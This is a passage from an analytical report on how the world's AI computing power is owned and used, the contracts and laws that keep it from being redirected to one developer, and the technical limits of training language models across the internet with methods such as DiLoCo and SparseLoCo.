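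A developer may also benefit from chips that it can't redirect to another job. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and until April 2026 it gave OpenAI part of the revenue. But OpenAI probably couldn't have told Microsoft to stop serving those customers and train a new model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them would raise the total by up to about 25 percent. Anthropic has similar arrangements with cloud companies, but it pays for the computing, so Epoch AI counts that computing in Anthropic's total, where it made up roughly a tenth in 2025.

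### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, they owned 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google has about a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, and Meta has about a tenth. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, and Epoch AI finds that their share has fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips, but Grunewald and Fist estimated those at a little over 100,000 in 2024, far fewer than the millions that each big American company owns.

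Nobody publishes a list of owners, so Epoch AI starts from chip sales and divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia, who attribute about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft and about 11 percent to Meta.

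Epoch AI then compares the results with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, the fraction of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen, which seems unlikely during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent. The evidence is weakest for Oracle, because only one firm had estimated its purchases for 2024.

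The ranges are fairly wide. Google's TPUs, for example, could amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against reading too much into overlapping ranges. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all its customers own more, and their ranking by chips owned may stay the same.

### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI was called xAI before SpaceX acquired it. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were in operation.

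| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the operating total. If chips take two quarters to start running rather than one, only about 12 million H100e were operating. DeepMind and Meta would also have had fewer, so the five would have used about 5.6 million, or 47 percent of the smaller total.

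The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because OpenAI disclosed how much power its computers could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this, using the power each type needs and the mix of types Nvidia was selling. As a check, it also calculated a figure from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e.

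Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence. The 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small. Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests its capacity could have been even smaller, since the bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's while 1.4 gigawatts is 74 percent of OpenAI's power. But Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it uses many Amazon and Google chips.

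For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies three estimates:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last factor is largely guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the total. The figure for Meta depends on a similar guess about how Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and its social networks.

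### From one developer to one site

A developer can't put everything it rents into one training run. OpenAI had 11 percent of the operating AI chips at the end of 2025, or about 5 percent of total compute counting home computers and phones. It also had around a billion users to serve. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve users, which leaves about 900,000 H100e for research and development.

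Experiments used more than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If they did again in 2025, final training runs had fewer than 450,000 H100e on average, under 3 percent of the operating total. Anthropic seems to have put a larger share of its compute into research. It spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI uses. That is about 60 percent of its reported cloud bill.

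OpenAI's chips were also in several places. According to Epoch AI, the largest site it used at the end of 2025 was Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which had 370,000 H100e and which the two companies shared. Its site in Abilene, Texas, had 250,000. The world's largest site was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which served Anthropic and had 470,000.

The next table shows how much training each of these pools could do in 100 days if all its chips worked on one model at 30 percent of their rated speed.

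| Pool at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of operating chips | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operating AI chips | 16 million | 100% | 4 × 10^28 |
| The five developers | 6.1 million | 38% | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| OpenAI, all uses | 1.74 million | 11% | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, research and development | 900,000 | 6% | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle | 470,000 | 3% | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Abilene | 250,000 | 1.6% | 6.5 × 10^26 |

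Abilene alone could have trained a model using slightly more compute than Grok 4, and all the operating chips together could have supplied 64 times as much as Abilene. That difference is large for a company but small compared with the range of estimates for training a human-level system, which in Cotra's anchors runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. Access to the rest of the world's chips would make such training possible only if it requires between about 6.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP, because Abilene could meet a smaller requirement alone and all the chips together could not meet a larger one.

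That range could well contain the answer, because the largest runs of late 2026 probably fall inside it. The range is also rising quickly, as the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 1.1 million H100e, more than twice what New Carlisle had nine months earlier. But the world's stock had grown nearly as fast, so Colossus 2 still had only 3 or 4 percent of the operating total.

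In an emergency, OpenAI could stop serving users and use all the chips it rents for training. This would roughly double its research compute, but it would lose most of its income.

### What the other chips do

About 10 million of the H100e running at the end of 2025 were not being used by any of the five developers. Google and Meta owned at most 2.7 million of these, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the chips they had in operation. Chinese companies probably had a little under a million. Most of the rest belonged to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and smaller cloud companies, and nobody has a good breakdown of what their customers do with them.

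One large use of AI chips is recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. These systems often use the same kind of neural network as a language model. Analysts think they used about half of Meta's AI chips in 2025, and Meta has a strong reason to keep the systems running. It reported that people were spending 30 percent more time on Instagram videos than a year before and, according to Epoch AI, credited much of the increase to better recommendations.

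Other chips run open models such as DeepSeek's or train smaller companies' models. Some generate images and speech, and some are used for biology or robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, which might be large. A developer that wants these chips has to displace their current users.

### How Anthropic got Colossus 1

A whole data centre can change users within weeks. In a deal announced on 6 May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its Grok models. Anthropic was to get the capacity in stages during May and June. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had five months earlier.

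Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips had made it hard for SpaceX to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX trained its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 instead. Anthropic said its deal with SpaceX would let it raise the usage limits on its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). At least some of the chips would therefore serve users. A site that is hard to link to others can still do this because a small group of chips can answer each request.

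Anthropic's right to use the site was fairly weak at first. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, but either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because computing for advanced AI was scarce.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. The earliest either side can now give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

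### Price, contracts and law

Colossus 1 had less than 2 percent of the world's operating AI compute, and its owner wanted to rent it out. Redirecting the rest would be much harder.

Price is the first obstacle. Even Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google agreed to pay about $4.50 per H100e an hour. The price on three-year contracts was $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. At $4.50 an hour, renting the other 10 million H100e for 100 days would cost about $110 billion, and a buyer that large would drive the price much higher.

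OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't easily afford that. Their combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But they can outbid other customers for smaller amounts of computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About half of this went to short-term deals at higher prices, based on the $5 billion figure that *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took from the company's filing.

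Many chips aren't for sale at ordinary prices because other customers have already reserved them. SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical for a large cloud contract. A developer that wants reserved chips must wait for the contract to end or pay the customer to give them up.

Law can also take compute away from a developer that has paid for it. In July 2026, a lawsuit sought to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the necessary permits. TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, a Chinese news report, said this could endanger part of Anthropic's contract. Export controls affect whole countries. Nvidia paused its official sales to China in 2025 after the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Huawei became China's main supplier. But export controls mostly determine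 who gets new chips and rarely move chips already running.

A government could try to redirect installed chips against their users' wishes. The United States is in the best position to do so, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Its Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other orders. Applying it to most of the country's data centres at once would stop many businesses from operating and surely lead to lawsuits. American companies also keep some of their chips in other countries, whose governments might object.

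### The leading developers' growing share

The gap between total and accessible compute may be narrowing. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year, while the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025.

If one developer's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third annually. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a share of 20 percent:

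share after n years = 20% × (4/3)^n

This gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and the trend can't continue much beyond five years because the two companies' share can't exceed 100 percent. Once they had most of the chips, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

The trend seems to have continued in 2026. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI thought would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power. The two would then have nearly 12 million H100e. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 42 million H100e would be running worldwide, and the two companies' share would have risen from 18 to 28 percent in a year. Delays to a few large sites could lower that projected share by several points.

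Anthropic has also signed contracts for much more capacity in later years. In April it committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). By the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, but it had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). It now also plans to set up its own data centres.

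Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the leading developers' growth. But some of the promised capacity may never arrive. In its amended filing, Anthropic listed $213.8 billion of commitments that can still be cancelled or that depend on another company's financing, buildings or permits. It expected only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by September 2027.

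When a company's share of the world's chips grows, its training compute grows by less, because it also has more users to serve. OpenAI gave research and development a smaller part of its compute in 2025 than in 2024, so its research compute grew less than fourfold even though it had four times as many chips.

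## Why one training run is hard to spread over the internet

A developer who could rent every AI chip in the world would still have to make them train one model together. Each correction to the model's parameters depends on the one before, so chips that share the work have to keep exchanging results. Most of the world's computers have network connections far too slow for the usual way of doing this.

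### What the chips exchange

In each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, working through its layers from first to last. The chips then go back through the layers to calculate the gradient. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how changing each parameter would affect the error in the predictions. A program called an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly, and the next step begins.

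Engineers divide this work in three main ways. In the first, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Before adjusting the parameters, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. The usual averaging method moves about two numbers over each group's link for every parameter in the model.

In pipeline parallelism, described earlier, groups hold different layers. They pass results called activations forwards and gradients of the same size backwards. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, the uncompressed activations for one 4,096-token piece of text would come to 671 megabits at each boundary between groups.

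In tensor parallelism, several chips share each multiplication within a layer. They have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, hundreds of times per step, so developers keep this traffic inside a server.

Large runs combine three ways of dividing the work. Falcon-180B's training run used 4,096 chips to train 64 copies of the model, with each copy's layers split into 8 groups and each layer split among 8 chips.

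The table compares typical links. The last column gives the time needed to exchange the gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model over a single link of that type, at 32 bits per number.

| Link | Speed | Delay | One exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | 400 GB/s | a few microseconds | 13 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 50 GB/s | a few microseconds | 2 minutes |
| Business internet line | 1.25 GB/s | 100 milliseconds | 72 minutes |
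| Home upload | 0.0075 GB/s | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | 8 days |

A data centre does much better than the figures in the table because it splits the gradients across thousands of links at once, while a home computer usually has only one link.

### Eight days per update

The 8-day figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The model in the example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, that takes about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), each update takes:

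2 × 671 × 10^9 parameters × 32 bits / (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days

All the updates together would take about 5,000 years, while DeepSeek completed its training run in under two months. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the same home connection could handle a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Memory is also a problem, because data parallelism requires every participant in the network to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 671-billion-parameter model takes almost 11 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of about 335 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

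### Limits that more bandwidth does not remove

Even with unlimited bandwidth, signals take time to travel. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for 4,800 kilometres. Data parallelism adds this delay about once per step, which is tolerable if a step lasts several seconds, but tensor parallelism adds it hundreds of times per step.

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a model this delay allows, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. Suppose a model has N parameters and learns from 20N tokens, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found most efficient. With batches of B tokens, training takes 20N/B steps. If the chips have to wait for each other four times per layer in every step, they can finish in time t only if:

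N ≤ t × B / (80 × layers × delay)

A three-month run with 4-million-token batches, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds could train a model with at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training that model would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than the world's chips could supply.

With a delay of 50 milliseconds, which is fairly good for the internet, the same formula gives a maximum of about 70 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of Grok 4's training compute. Because of this limit, Avraham and colleagues used only data and pipeline parallelism between nodes.

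Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, and so the time spent waiting, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction for the training text as a whole, and a larger batch makes that estimate less noisy. Beyond the critical batch size, the noise is so low that adding text takes more compute but hardly improves the step. DeepSeek's 63-million-token batch contains about 15,000 pieces of text of 4,096 tokens each, enough for 15,000 home computers to process one piece each. A million computers would have to split pieces among themselves or use a wastefully large batch.

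As in a data centre, the slowest participant holds up the rest, and a pipeline moves only as fast as its slowest group. In the run by Avraham and colleagues, the slowest group was the last one, whose data-centre chips were busy 81 percent of the time. The middle groups, which included the volunteers' machines, were busy only about 46 percent of the time, partly because the organisers kept spare capacity there. The organisers also turned away computers with download speeds below 200 Mbps or delays above 80 milliseconds.

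### The 2 × 10^28 FLOP limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated that, even inside a data centre, a run of up to three months on present technology could use chips efficiently only up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic, so chips would spend time idle.

Larger training runs are harder to spread across chips because total training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the work in one batch grows roughly in proportion to that size. To finish a larger run on time, the developer must divide each batch among many more chips, which leaves each chip with smaller multiplications. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but requires moving only 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold, so with smaller multiplications, chips spend a larger share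 of their time on memory and communication.

The analysis assumes that every parameter is active for every token, that the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. On these assumptions, the hypothetical 100-day run on 20 million H100e is 2.5 times the largest size that would be efficient, and 30 percent utilisation would be too optimistic.

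The limit depends most on the batch-size assumption. A few days before the analysis appeared, Zhang and colleagues published experiments in which the critical batch size grew faster, as 17.75 × tokens^0.47. According to Epoch AI, this formula raises the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. That is almost 30 times what all the chips sold by September 2026 could do in 100 days, so the limit would no longer matter in practice.

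The right formula for the critical batch size of very large runs is unknown. For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 275 million tokens, while an extrapolation from later work by Bergsma and colleagues gives 1.1 billion.

### Synchronising less often

Nodes with slow links can train for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method for this is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each round has five steps:

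1. All M nodes start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own data. Node m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends this to the others.
4. The nodes average these differences to get Δ.
5. They use Δ as if it were a gradient to update the shared parameters. This is the outer step.

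The outer step uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running record, v, of earlier rounds:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

μ, which is typically 0.9, controls how slowly the record fades, and η sets the step size. Momentum moves the shared model further in directions that stay consistent across several rounds. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the outer step averages the nodes' parameters, and this worked worse in the experiments.

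Each exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps. If H is 500, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years of communication falls to about ten years.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with a 150-million-parameter model on eight nodes. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), while ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same compute and 500 times the communication. But using the same compute for eight times as many steps in sequence lowered perplexity to 14.72, so the eight nodes saved time but used compute less efficiently. Adding more nodes soon stopped helping. Sixty-four nodes used four times as much data and compute as 16 but did no better.

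*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a later Google study, simulated training across several sites to estimate how much bandwidth a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 1.7 gigabits per second, which is still 28 times the upload speed of a typical home.

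### Sending smaller updates

Nodes can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with SparseLoCo, a method that combines 30 inner steps with compression. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, and a node sends only the 64 largest changes in each block (top-k selection). It rounds each change to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to give its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send every change at 32 bits.

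Simply discarding the other changes would lose a lot of information, so each node saves them for later rounds. This is called error feedback. With e for the saved remainder and Q for the rounding to 2 bits:

message = Q(top-k(βe + Δₘ))

e ← βe + Δₘ − message

If a parameter keeps changing in the same direction by amounts too small to send, the remainder builds up until it is among the 64 largest. The factor β, set to 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly.

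Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 nodes, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They list connection limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload over one 110 Mbps connection. That is about twice the reported communication time, so the limits may apply to each of a node's eight or more chips.

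Every node also downloads the updates from all the others. With 20 nodes, each downloads about 40 gigabytes per round. With 10,000 nodes, each would download 20 terabytes, so a much larger network would need another way to combine the updates.

### Communicating while computing

Nodes can keep training while they exchange data. In Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, the nodes divide the model into fragments and synchronise each one at a different point in the round, which spreads out the traffic. They apply each fragment's average a few steps late so that they can train while it is in transit. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, also from 2025, describes a similar delay for the whole outer update. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo, with numbers rounded to 4 bits, reduces communication about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

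Nodes in Streaming DiLoCo can still go only as fast as the slowest node. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removes this restriction. Each node sends its fragments to a central program, which waits only briefly for slow nodes, then merges what has arrived, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text.

The team tested this on eight groups of chips from two generations of Google's TPUs, some noticeably slower than others. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time. Without waiting, useful work rose to 100 percent of the time, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A short grace period kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

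The method also loses less time to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips. Training split across eight decoupled nodes did useful work 88 percent of the time, and a 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored about the same with either method.

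Decoupled DiLoCo also tested chips that were free only part of the time. Expanding the run from 4 to 16 nodes whenever spare chips became available cut training time by 38 percent. Ordinary data parallelism cut it by only 20 percent, because it lost time bringing the new chips into the run.

### Splitting the model between homes

These methods still require each node to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism doesn't, so gaming cards can help train a model much too large for any one of them. But the nodes must send each other 671 megabits of activations for each piece of text, which takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbps, far longer than the calculation.

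Avraham and colleagues reduced this traffic a hundredfold by changing the model itself. Each layer of their language model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of 5,120 numbers for each token. They restricted the layers' outputs to about 51 independent directions, the same ones throughout the model. A node can therefore send 51 numbers per token, and the next node reconstructs all 5,120 exactly. The transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

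The restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape. The training error stayed close to that of a run in a data centre, but that run used the same restriction, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the restriction worsens training.

Nodes that hold the same layers also have to keep their copies similar. Avraham and colleagues had these nodes average 5 percent of their parameters with one another every 20 steps, while training continued. Slightly old values work for this because parameters change slowly, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

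Larger models make pipelines easier to run over slow links, because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the activations sent between stages. Each unit of computing then needs about half as much bandwidth. But a gaming card's memory is fixed, so a larger model also needs more stages, and every extra stage adds delay.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. Each node needs a copy of the model, but it can generate attempts on its own and send back only text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes keep generating with an old copy, often two to five updates behind, while they download the new one. The chips that adjust the parameters can stay together in one data centre.

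In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the start-up Prime Intellect, the generating nodes used four times as much compute as the training nodes, according to Epoch AI. Most of the work in such a run can therefore be done on scattered machines.

Model size still matters. At 8 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 21 minutes to download at 200 Mbps, while a trillion-parameter model takes 11 hours. If the developer updates the larger model every few minutes, a node downloading at that speed would always be working with a copy far too old.

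### The price in compute

Low-communication training saves bandwidth but usually needs more compute to reach the same quality, because the nodes' copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight costs about 1.5 times the compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the price for 10,000 nodes is:

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Suppose each of the 10,000 nodes is a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Together they have a rated speed of about 200,000 H100e. If training over the internet takes six times as much compute as training in one data centre, the nodes would match only about 33,000 H100e housed together, roughly an eighth of the Abilene site's capacity at the end of 2025.

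Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it is based on experiments by Charles and colleagues that never used more than eight nodes. The same experiments can also support quite different estimates of the extra compute needed. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their results, in which the model's error is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M nodes. Since compute grows with N², M nodes need M^0.24 times as much compute as one node to reach the same error, which is 1.6 times as much for eight nodes and about 9 times as much for 10,000.

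This formula assumes that the number of nodes matters equally at every model size, but in the experiments it mattered less for larger models. Using eight nodes instead of one raised the error by 3.3 percent for a model with 90 million parameters and by 1.5 percent for one with 2.4 billion. By the same conversion, matching the one-node error would take about 1.9 times as much compute for the smaller model and 1.3 times as much for the larger one. Extrapolating from the larger model gives a factor of about 4 for 10,000 nodes.

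In the largest tests, training with four nodes gave an error 0.18 percent higher than ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The gap might keep shrinking as models grow, but these results don't clearly support that.

Studies from 2026 have tested more nodes. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) tested 8 to 96 nodes and confirmed that adding nodes without adding data makes the model worse. One reason is that each node gets a smaller part of the batch, so its gradients are noisier. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient by an amount that depends on this noise, and averaging the nodes' results afterwards doesn't fully correct the resulting error. Optimisers that even out the noise across directions did up to 6 percent better at 96 nodes. The gap to ordinary training also narrowed as models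 and datasets grew.

How nodes share updates can matter even more. In *SPICE* (2026), each node exchanges updates with only some of the others. *SPICE* reports that going from 8 to 128 nodes raised a 134-million-parameter model's error by 10.3 percent when each node had four partners, but by only 1.3 percent when the number of partners grew to 64, half the network. If the formula from Charles and colleagues holds here, these increases correspond to roughly 7 and 1.3 times the compute. However, nodes with 64 partners send 16 times as many messages as nodes with four.

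Evidence conflicts on how long nodes can train alone. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated long intervals better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by contrast, reports that extending the interval to 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

These models are all far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes cost estimates above 10^26 FLOP as especially uncertain. Its formula for converting a loss of quality into extra compute comes from runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the true cost could be higher or lower.

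Despite these drawbacks, Epoch AI expects that developers could combine enough of these methods to keep bandwidth from limiting internet training any time soon. However, nobody has tested all the methods together at large scale.

### Company data centres and strangers' machines

A company with its own data centres can avoid most of these problems by building faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a training run across 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Together the sites would use 10 gigawatts and could do about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, as much as the run on 20 million H100e considered earlier.

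The example model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, it needs 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants the data exchange for each update to take less than a quarter of a second, so that communication adds at most five days to the run. This requires links of 6 petabits per second, the combined upload capacity of 100 million home connections at 60 Mbps each.

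Such a network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the chips. Because the sites synchronise at every step, the training is mathematically the same as training at a single site, and it doesn't need the extra compute that DiLoCo does.

The result depends partly on the batch size. If the critical batch is 275 million tokens, as the formula from Zhang and colleagues implies, each step lasts only 1.2 seconds and communication takes nearly a fifth as long as computing. The company could shorten the communication time by buying more bandwidth, since fibre is a small part of the cost.

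Companies have already trained models across more than one data centre. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data centres, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. But existing sites can be hard to combine, as SpaceX reportedly found when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to connect several when they can't get enough power in one place.

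Training a model across strangers' machines is hard partly because internet connections are slow. In one second, even a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection with a 100-millisecond delay can send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters. The machines also have different chips, their owners can leave at any time, and some owners may send useless or harmful updates.

Someone therefore has to check the nodes' work. In the run by Lidin and colleagues, a validator tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model on the data each node was supposed to use. The organisers also kept spare nodes active to replace any that failed. On average, 24.4 nodes were active in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them were used in the shared model.

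## What internet computing projects have gathered and trained

Several groups have trained language models on machines in different places, linked by the ordinary internet. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Slow connections are part of the reason the runs have been this small, but developers have made good progress on that problem. Finding enough machines whose owners will lend them is harder.

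### The models so far

The table lists the main models that groups have trained from scratch in this way, with training compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column compares each model's compute with Grok 4's, which was 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest company training run of late 2026 probably used about six times as much compute as Grok 4's.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4 |
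|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,100 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/19,000 |

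Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each, and chose the participants itself. Based on its test results, Epoch AI rates it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained with similar compute and released around the same time. This comparison suggests that training over the internet reduced quality only slightly, although it is an imperfect comparison because Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming.

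Nous Research's Consilience 40B did much worse for its compute. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. It scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent. They tested a version from a project that was still in progress and were comparing it with their own model, Covenant-72B.

Orion-100B has the most parameters but was barely trained. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the company Macrocosmos split the model among 48 A100s, older Nvidia data-centre chips, at five sites in the United States. The company stopped the run after about two days to save money. The network processed around 9,000 tokens a second. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs 2 trillion tokens, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The test run showed that the network could keep working, but it didn't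 produce a useful model.

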